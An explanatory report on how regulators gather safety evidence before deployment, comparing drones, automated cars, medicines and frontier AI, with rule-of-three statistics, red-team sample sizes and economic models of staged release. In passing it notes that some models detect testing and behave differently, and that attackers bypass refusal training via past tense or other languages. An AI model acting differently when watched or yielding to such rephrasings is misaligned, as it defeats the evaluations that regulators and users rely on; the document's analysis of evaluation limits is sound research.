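# How regulators can learn about AI risks before deployments generate data

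## Why rules need data that only deployment seems to provide

Safety rules for a technology are usually based on a record of how it fails. Regulators count crashes, side effects or near misses, decide how many they can tolerate, and set limits to match. A new technology has no such record. The obvious way to get one is to let people use the technology, but regulators are reluctant to allow that without rules, so their caution can hold back the data they need to write those rules. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medicines have all faced this problem, and governments now face it with artificial intelligence (AI).

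American drone regulation is a well-documented case. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule, known as Part 107, that let people fly drones of under 55 pounds without individual approval, in daylight, below 400 feet, away from people and within the operator's sight. Inspecting a long pipeline or delivering a parcel usually means flying beyond visual line of sight, where the crew cannot watch the drone and steer it clear of other aircraft. To get a waiver for such a flight, the operator had to persuade the FAA that it would be safe. *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), a report by a National Academies expert committee, describes how FAA staff often asked for more data to settle each remaining uncertainty, while the agency was reluctant to approve the flights that would have produced that data.

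The National Academies committee put part of the blame on incentives. FAA staff could reasonably conclude that allowing a new risk might end their careers, while the status quo looked safe, whatever benefits were lost. The committee recalled one such loss from 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, when the FAA refused to let a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that was fuelled and ready, survey the disaster area.

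Congress told the FAA in 2012 to bring drones into the national airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that under the proposal, operators would fly at or below 400 feet in areas the agency had approved, and would have to keep records and report information. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026, four days before the statutory deadline, that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July.

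Missing data cannot explain all of those fourteen years. As late as January 2026, the FAA was asking for comments on whether crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should give way to drones, which is partly a question of who should bear the burden of sharing the airspace. Some flights could also produce data before there was a general rule, since the agency granted some waivers and ran pilot programmes from 2017 onwards. But these flights accumulated slowly and depended on case-by-case permission.

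The *evidence bootstrapping problem* is that safety rules need deployment data and deployment needs safety rules. This can hold up either deployment or the rules. The regulator withheld permission for drones, so data stayed scarce. AI developers mostly need no permission, so deployment runs ahead of the rules and companies hold much of the evidence.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

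The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem, which he called the dilemma of control, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018), and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the late loss of control to politics as much as engineering: people and institutions adjust to a technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it, and they obstruct the controls that experience has shown to be desirable.

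Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that remain easy to correct. Genus and Stirling later reviewed his work critically in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, with a focus on accountability in innovation. More important here is the dilemma's assumption that knowledge grows over time because the technology is spreading. BVLOS drones did not spread much, so for over a decade they stayed easy to control and waiting taught regulators little. A regulator in that position has time to learn in small steps, if it is willing to take them.

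AI policymakers face their own version of this problem, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) called the "evidence dilemma". They must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence while harm may occur. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap suddenly. The report is a survey of research that 96 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produced after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. It also described two partial solutions that companies and governments were developing: commitments that trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and requirements that developers show evidence of safety before release.

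A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restated the dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warning that early action can entrench interventions that do not work. They traced the shortage of evidence to two causes. First, nobody can yet reliably predict from tests how a model will behave in use. Second, developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, such as the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests.

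Disclosure laws can't produce knowledge that nobody has, but where a company already holds the evidence, a regulator can get it without further deployment. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI researchers from around the world therefore asked policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that would generate evidence.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for artificial general intelligence, argues that for severe harms it is not viable to observe first and mitigate afterwards. It separates risks that need research and mitigation now from those that can wait for evidence about the relevant capabilities. This division is sensible, but deciding which risks can wait also has to rest on early and incomplete evidence.

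### Four fields and their regulators

For drone flights, the FAA generally requires a certified aircraft, a licensed pilot and approval to enter the airspace. Part 107 removed the aircraft certification requirement for small drones that stay within its limits. Because drones carry no people, regulators worry mainly about collisions with other aircraft and injuries to people on the ground, whereas the FAA has traditionally measured safety by the risk to those on board.

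In the United States, the federal government and the states share regulation of automated vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets federal vehicle standards, and manufacturers certify their own compliance, without federal approval of a model before it goes on sale. States decide who may drive on their roads, and some, including California, require a permit for testing and further permission before a company can carry the public without a driver. European countries do more of the checking before sale, by approving each vehicle type. The harm in question is crashes, which human drivers also cause, so regulators have a long record to compare against.

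Medicines face the strictest premarket controls. The US Food and Drug Administration, or the European Commission on the advice of the European Medicines Agency, must authorise a new drug before a company can market it. Until then, the company may give it to people almost only in trials, which can begin once laboratory and animal studies have given some assurance of safety. Some side effects are too rare or too slow to appear in a trial. An ineffective drug can also do harm if patients take it instead of one that works.

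A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires an agency to approve one before release, and developers mostly decide for themselves what to test and when to stop. Bengio and colleagues recorded that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal duties. The possible harms include fraud and cyberattacks by criminals and dangerous advice to users who meant no harm. Some researchers also fear that systems could escape human control.

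### What is different about frontier models

The other three technologies each have a fairly definite use. A company tests a drug for a particular disease in a particular group of patients, and an operator asks to fly a given drone over a given area. But people may use the same general-purpose AI model to write software and to answer medical questions, and testers cannot anticipate every use. Bengio and colleagues add that a few models underlie applications in many sectors, so one fault can appear in all of them at once.

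The best frontier models also improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. A regulator who spends two years collecting data on one model may end up with excellent data on a product that hardly anyone still uses, and those data may not apply to its successor. Drug regulators seldom face this problem, because a tablet sold today will be chemically the same in ten years.

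Copying also makes some AI models impossible to withdraw. A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training has adjusted. Some developers publish them, and, as Bengio noted, there is then no way to roll back every copy. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can withdraw a model, just as an aviation authority can ground a drone or a drug agency can order tablets off the shelves. But once others have copies of the weights, regulators can no longer rely on a permit that depends on the power to take a step back.

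The last difference is when harm can begin. Ordinary product regulation puts its main check at the point of sale or first public use, on the assumption that products can do little harm to outsiders before then. *Internal deployment*, a developer's own use of a model, including in testing, weakens that assumption. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and a model that can write code and operate a computer can do damage before it is released. Testing for a dangerous capability also carries some risk, since it may mean asking a model to do something dangerous. A check at release would come too late to prevent harm from internal use, including testing.

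### Five ways to get evidence early

Regulators have tried five main designs, often in combination. They differ in who bears the risk while the evidence comes in.

In a *controlled trial*, researchers give one group the new technology and another group a placebo or the usual alternative, then count the outcomes in both. Few people are exposed, and in medicine they have agreed to take part.

*Simulation-based evidence* comes from a model or test environment that stands in for real use. It includes computer models of mid-air collisions, virtual roads for automated cars, and AI capability evaluations, in which testers set a model tasks such as finding a software flaw. Producing it normally poses little risk to outsiders, but somebody has to show that the results carry over to real use.

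A *pilot zone* is a place or programme where authorities relax the ordinary rules so that people can use a technology while others observe. Regulatory sandboxes, which began in finance, are one form. The public inside the zone bears some of the risk and may not have had a say in the decision.

A *staged permit* widens permission in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the one before. The National Academies committee wanted the FAA to approve single operations with restrictions, widen the approvals as flight data accumulated, and then permit routine flights. It reasoned that an uncertain risk is not the same as a high one, and that accepting it with reasonable precautions is how one gets the data to measure it. The argument suits small drones, whose failures are mostly local, but it is weaker where the first failure could be very large.

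*Mandatory incident reporting* is a legal duty to tell an authority about specified events within a set time. A drone operator in the United States has ten days to report a serious injury or damage above $500. Reporting suits technologies already in use, and its evidence comes from people they have already harmed.

### When data are usable

All five designs produce numbers, which are easy to mistake for evidence. *Usable data* pass five tests. The small examples below were chosen because each fails at least one test.

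1. The outcome must be relevant: the data should measure the harm itself, or a *surrogate measure*, something quick to observe that reliably stands in for it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly moved, so a regulator who saw only the benchmarks would have noticed nothing.

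2. Somebody must know the *exposure*, the amount of use over which the events occurred, whether in miles, flights, patients or queries. Drone incident reports in the United States rose from about 25 a month in 2014 to about 125 a month in 2016, according to the National Academies committee, which gave no flight totals beside them. If flights doubled over those years, reports per flight rose two and a half times. If flights grew tenfold, reports per flight halved.

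3. There must be a *comparator*, a baseline against which to judge the new technology. About 0.07% of people who use the chatbot ChatGPT in a given week show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania, which comes to roughly 490,000 people. That figure has an outcome and an exposure. It lacks the share of similar people who do not use ChatGPT and show the same signs, and without it nobody can tell whether the chatbot causes crises, prevents them or merely meets them. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence of a causal link.

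4. Reporting has to be complete and consistent, or a change in the count may only be a change in who bothers to report. Bengio found that reports of harm from AI-generated fake content, such as voice-cloning fraud and sexual images of real people, were common, while reliable statistics on their frequency were lacking. Victims may stay silent out of shame, or never learn that the voice on the telephone was synthetic. The National Academies committee saw a similar weakness coming in drones and urged the FAA and industry to agree on a minimum set of safety data for operators to pool, although it left the pooling voluntary.

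5. The data must affect an actual decision. Organisations that flew larger drones under an FAA certificate of authorisation had to share data with the agency. Yet the agency had few standards on which to base its approvals, the National Academies committee found, and applicants could not predict the outcome. An operator could hand over a spotless flight record without knowing what record would have been good enough. The committee's proposed remedy was procedural: any FAA official who voted no should have to explain what would turn the vote into a yes.

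## How much testing it takes to show that a rare harm is rare

Statisticians can work out how much a spotless record proves, and for rare harms it proves less than most people expect. Suppose a technology fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial may be a mile, a patient or a query, and suppose the trials are independent of one another. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5%:

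(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this upper limit the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The approximation works well for more than about 30 patients.

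The 5% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

If 3,000 people receive a new drug in a trial and none has a particular serious reaction, the upper limit on the reaction's rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If a million patients later take the drug, about 1,000 could have the reaction without contradicting the trial. Only people who took the drug count, so if half of the 3,000 had received a placebo, the limit would be one in 500.

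AI developers often test models on fixed sets of prompts that try to draw out harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the failure rate of a model that gives no harmful answers in such a test. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to one in 701. But deployed models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). If those queries resembled the test prompts, a failure rate of one in 701 would mean 1.4 million harmful answers per billion queries. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require three million test answers, all of them harmless.

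### How far automated cars would have to drive

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND on how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Putting that rate into the formula gives 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, more than any company then had, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

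The required test distance depends on the confidence level, which reflects how often a regulator is willing to conclude wrongly that a harm is rare. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and that level would cut the distance to about 64 million miles.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without killing anyone. Over that distance it would kill three people on average. Kalra and Paddock therefore then asked two harder questions, which allow for some deaths.

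Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. They assumed that the true rate equals the human one and that deaths occur independently. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is then about 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Setting this to 0.2 gives 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

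The other was how far they would have to drive to show an improvement over people. Here Kalra and Paddock assumed that the cars are in fact 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked for 95% confidence and 80% *power*, which is the chance that the test detects the improvement if it is real. With h as the human death rate and r as the cars' rate, the distance is

n = r × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(h − r)]²

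where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. The answer is about 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would be 215 billion, because the gap between the two rates is squared.

Kalra and Paddock repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths. The years are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

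| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

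These figures are somewhat low because they treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.12 by 2015 (Kalra 2017, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*).

A bigger fleet shortens the wait. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) points out that 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in six weeks. But a regulator would have to let 10,000 unproven cars onto the road. Showing a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, which only mass deployment could provide. Over that distance, the cars would kill about 99 people, compared with about 124 for human drivers.

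Comparing AI models also requires large samples. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance would be only 23%.

### What one failure does to the limit

If one of the n trials fails, the upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing one failure or none:

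(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With one failure in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.74/n. A single death would raise the distance the cars must drive from 275 million miles to about 435 million. One serious reaction among the 3,000 patients would raise the limit from one in 1,000 to about one in 630. A second failure would raise the limit to 6.3/n.

How much a failure should worry a tester depends on how many failures the tester expected. Kaur supposes that a tester runs 520 prompts to find out whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. Seeing no failures is about 14 times more likely at the lower rate. Seeing exactly one is still about seven times more likely at the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times.

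A test with no failures is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If the question is whether the rate is 0.01% or 0.005%, that result is only 1.03 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, so it barely helps to tell them apart. One failure would almost double the odds that the higher rate is correct. It would also show that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of harmless answers can rule out.

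### Where the formula breaks

The rule of three assumes that the n trials are independent and all test the same system under the conditions of real use. Tests of new technologies tend to violate all three assumptions.

Software updates change the system, so if a developer retrains a car's driving software after 200 million clean miles, the new version has, strictly speaking, driven none of them. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) say that assessors tend to carry over the old record in full or throw it away. They propose giving it partial credit. In their example, the software stays the same and the season changes from winter to summer. Although the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

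*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much testing a new software version needs when the old version has a clean record. If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse, a longer clean record for the old one at first reduces the testing needed, then increases it. This is because a nearly perfect record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, which makes it more likely that the new one is worse.

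Test conditions may also differ from real use. A clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for other inputs unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Kaur concedes that prompts imitating attackers should look unusual, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, in which case adding more prompts of the same kind does not help.

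Failures are often correlated, because test writers tend to produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Suppose the prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. A set of 520 prompts then provides about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that most failures came from a small share of prompts, so a tester whose set omits those prompts will greatly underestimate the failure rate.

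Identical copies raise the same problem on a larger scale. Ten thousand cars could drive 275 million miles in six weeks, but they would all run the same software and might all receive the same faulty map update on the same morning. For faults that affect the whole fleet at once, the sample is closer to 42 days than to 275 million miles. By the rule of three, 42 days without a fleet-wide failure are still consistent with such failures on up to about 7% of days.

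Finally, the formula describes failures that people run into by chance, but attackers search for them. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, somebody who automates a million attempts has a 63% chance of getting it, and can then reuse or publish the prompt that worked. Developers hire experts to search in the same way (red-teaming), but their attempts are easy to miscount. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial.

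### Ways of needing less data

All the methods that reduce the amount of testing do so by adding an assumption.

The simplest way to reduce the testing needed is to count a lesser harm that happens more often. Automated cars need to drive only 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that they match the human rate of reported crashes. Using this result to judge deaths assumes that automated cars have the same ratio of deaths to crashes as human drivers, about one death for every 174 reported crashes. But an automated car might almost never scrape a parked car and still fail to detect a lorry blocking a motorway, so it could crash less often than human drivers and still cause more deaths per mile. The human crash rate is also uncertain, as Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported.

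A *surrogate measure* need not be a harm itself. It is reliable only if whatever improves it also reduces the harm it stands in for, among the people or uses that matter. Correlation with the harm is not enough. For example, fever often accompanies infection, but a drug can lower the fever without affecting the infection.

Zhao and colleagues reject one popular surrogate measure of self-driving car safety, the trend in *disengagements*, which are occasions when a human driver takes over. A company can reduce disengagements by improving its software or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Likewise, a developer can train a model to refuse the exact wording of known test prompts, but attackers may still get through by using the past tense or another language.

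Jones and colleagues tried a more informative surrogate for AI models. They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did, so a query that produces one once in 1,000 attempts counts as a near miss. They then fitted a line, on a suitable scale, to the ten highest probabilities in a test set and extended it to predict the worst query in a much larger set. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method is useful, but it assumes that real queries resemble the test queries and that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and real deployments involve far larger increases.

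With *Bayesian* methods, the assessor states how likely various failure rates seemed before the test, then uses the results to update those beliefs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If the assessor expects the new one to be similar, and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%, the limit falls to 0.11%, sixteen times lower, without testing more patients. This lower limit is right only if the two agents really are alike.

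For cars, Zhao and colleagues took a more cautious approach. Their assessor states only a degree of confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and they then calculate using the worst assumption compatible with that belief. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as people, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Two regulators could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same record. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on simulations and on checks of simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. That is reasonable, but 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is hard to justify with such evidence.

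Aviation copes with limited testing partly by claiming less at first. An aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights over its lifetime, but test flights before certification might number only 1,000. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that certification initially needs to justify confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft of the type are flying. The record from those months then supports a claim about the next six, when the fleet is larger. This approach still relies on prior confidence in the design, and it works only if society can tolerate a failure in the early months.

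The last method is to test the hard cases deliberately, as scenario tests for cars do. Suppose all fatal crashes happen in 1% of miles, say on wet roads at night. Then driving 2.75 million of those miles without a fatal crash gives as much evidence of safety as driving 275 million ordinary miles without one. But the tester has to know which miles are dangerous and how common they are in real driving, and a danger nobody thought of will not be in the sample. Searches for harmful AI outputs can likewise miss a failure because testers looked in the wrong place, as Jones and colleagues note, or find one so rare that no user would ever encounter it.

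A skilled search can still provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts, if it separates dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. An acceptable model is then nine times as likely as a dangerous one to withstand the campaign. To get evidence that strong about a harm with a rate of one in 1,000, a tester would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, an acceptable model would be only 1.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to withstand it. Developers can estimate the campaign's success rate against dangerous models by trying it on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur reports that they routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. Without it, an outsider cannot tell how much evidence a failed attack provides.

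## Whether to deploy in order to learn: economic models and the policy dispute

When tests cannot show that a harm is rare enough, a regulator may still find out by letting people use the technology. Whether this is worth the risk depends on the *value of information*, which is how much the regulator expects the new evidence to improve its decision.

### A two-year example

Suppose a regulator controls a new product for two years. Full use brings benefits worth 10 a year, but there is a 40% chance that the product is dangerous, in which case full use also causes damage of 30 a year. On average, a year of full use is worth 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2, so a regulator who expected to learn nothing would ban the product.

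Now suppose that use reveals the danger. In the first year, the regulator can ban the product, release it to a tenth of users, or release it to everyone. If the product is dangerous, a full release will certainly reveal this by the end of the year, and a limited release has a 50% chance of doing so. A safe product never causes a false alarm. The regulator then decides what to allow in the second year. The table gives the total expected value over both years in two cases, one where the regulator can withdraw the product and one where everyone who received it keeps using it.

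| First-year choice | Withdrawal possible | Withdrawal impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Limited release | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Full release | 4 | −4 |

The ban is worth nothing because the regulator learns nothing from it. The regulator starts the second year with the same 40% and bans the product again. This is a simple example of the evidence bootstrapping problem.

A full release loses 2 on average in the first year. If the regulator can withdraw a dangerous product, there is a 60% chance of gaining 10 in the second year and no risk of further losses, so the expected total is −2 + 6 = 4. If the regulator cannot withdraw it, the release loses another 2 on average in the second year, for an expected total of −4.

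A limited release has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first year. There is an 80% chance that it raises no alarm, in which case the chance of danger falls from 40% to 25%. Full use is then worth 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 2.5 a year, so the regulator goes ahead. The information is therefore worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, and subtracting the first-year loss leaves a total of 1.8. If withdrawal is impossible, the total falls to 1.4, because a tenth of users may be left with a product known to be dangerous.

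So the best choice is a full release if the regulator can withdraw the product, and a limited release otherwise. But withdrawal only prevents future damage. If a dangerous product caused more than 40 in damage in its first year, a full release would be worse than a ban even if the regulator could then withdraw the product completely.

### Learning by waiting or by using

The best-known economic case for slow adoption assumes that regulators can learn without anyone using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Society becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted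 the technology.

If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should adopt the new one when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

Here N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technology, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the probability currently assigned to a disaster coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss if the sector cannot switch back, where d is the damage as a multiple of output and ρ is the discount rate.

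Under the formula, when damage exceeds output, faster growth of the new technology eventually calls for slower adoption. As gₙ approaches ρ, the possible loss grows without limit, while a short delay forgoes only a small share of the benefits still to come. If damage is smaller than output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate their model with an initial 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Much of this slowness comes from the assumed 20-year wait, because two decades without a disaster lower its estimated probability only from 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that nobody knows the true values.

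Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with the sectors where the harm to others is greatest. A uniform tax can delay adoption without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. Regulators usually create sandboxes to learn from what happens inside them, but this one only keeps the technology out of high-damage sectors for a time, because in the model nobody learns from using it.

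Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this assumption. In his two-period model, harm shows up only through use, and the chance of detecting it equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If adoption is reversible, learning is then a reason to adopt sooner. With benefit b, damage d and a discount factor δ for the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below

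(1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

compared with b/d when there is nothing to learn. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.) With the numbers from the two-year example and no discounting, the highest acceptable chance of danger rises from 33% to 50%.

If adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on what the regulator believed at the start. A regulator who would have adopted AI anyway should slow down to avoid being stuck with a mistake, while one who would have banned it may do better to allow some use. In the example, if the chance of danger is 35% and detection works as Gans assumes, the best policy is to release the product to slightly under half of users. If the chance is 40%, no release is worthwhile.

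The two papers differ mainly on where evidence comes from. If a year of study without any use had a 50% chance of exposing the danger in the example, and use did not raise that chance, then banning the product for a year and deciding afterwards would be worth 2. That is more than a limited release is worth, and more than a full release is worth whether or not withdrawal is possible. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they concede that learning from use might justify experiments in a few sectors.

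Each assumption is right for some harms. Gans expects laboratory study to work when a technology behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many physical products do, and to work less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. Laboratory tests can show whether a model will explain how to make a poison, but they are much less likely to show whether ten years of AI homework help will leave students less able to write.

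### Optimistic developers and applicants who pay

The value of a small release also depends on how much it reveals. Under Gans's rule, releasing the product to a tenth of users would expose a danger only 10% of the time. If none appeared within a year, the chance of danger would fall from 40% to 37.5%, and the regulator would still ban the product, so the trial would have been pointless.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that regulators learn the most from the first users in a test. In their model, a test on μ users produces information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees information and α is less than 1. If κ is the whole population and α is 0.3, testing on a tenth of users gives a 50% chance of information, as in the two-year example. Because the model also assumes that tests have no fixed cost, some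 testing is worthwhile whenever immediate release looks too risky and withdrawal is possible. Common harms may well fit this curve, but the rule of three implies that it overstates how much small tests reveal about rare ones.

The model focuses mainly on developers who are more optimistic than society about the harm their product will do. The regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are. A tax equal to the actual damage would normally make a company take that damage into account, but a developer who expects no damage expects no tax and releases anyway. A tax on expected damage could correct for the optimism if the regulator knew how large it was. Asking developers does not help, because they could lower their tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than they are.

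In the model, the best policy is for the regulator to limit the number of users at first, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results. The regulator does not need to know what developers believe. Guerreiro and colleagues see a real example in Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, although Anthropic, rather than a regulator, set the limits.

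They judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, however, so a regulator that is too pessimistic will impose limits that are optimal only under its own mistaken beliefs. The recommendation has also changed. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found that approval or mandatory testing was not enough, and that testing combined with liability for harm came close to the best outcome.

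If release is irreversible, the 2026 paper recommends dropping the test and allowing only products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. In Gans's model, a partial release can still be worthwhile, because only adopters are stuck with the technology and the regulator can stop others from adopting it. His version fits a hospital that has rebuilt its records around an AI system, but the all-or-nothing version is more realistic for an AI model with published weights.

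In the models discussed so far, evidence comes free with use or time. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) instead models an applicant, such as a drug company, that pays for every experiment. The results are public. The applicant gains from approval whether or not the product is good, and it can give up whenever success looks too unlikely. The regulator does not pay for the research, so it always wants more. But a stricter approval standard makes the applicant give up sooner and can therefore produce less evidence.

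Henry and Ottaviani find that the regulator and the applicant both gain if the regulator commits to a standard in advance, and that this standard should be lower than the one it would otherwise insist on. The FAA's open-ended requests for drone data resemble the case in which the regulator makes no such commitment. Making officials explain their "no" votes, as the National Academies committee proposed, would move the agency closer to committing to a standard.

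They also conclude that when research or delay is expensive enough, society does better if the applicant decides when to stop testing and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. If both cost nothing, that arrangement leads to too many harmful products being approved, and society does better with a committed regulator. The case for giving applicants this power weakens when they can hide bad results, as AI developers often can. The model also treats approval as final, so it cannot be used to work out when a regulator should approve a product early and watch what happens.

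### What waiting for better cars would cost

A regulator that keeps a product off the market also leaves existing harms in place. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) uses a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves to compare road deaths under different introduction dates for autonomous vehicles.

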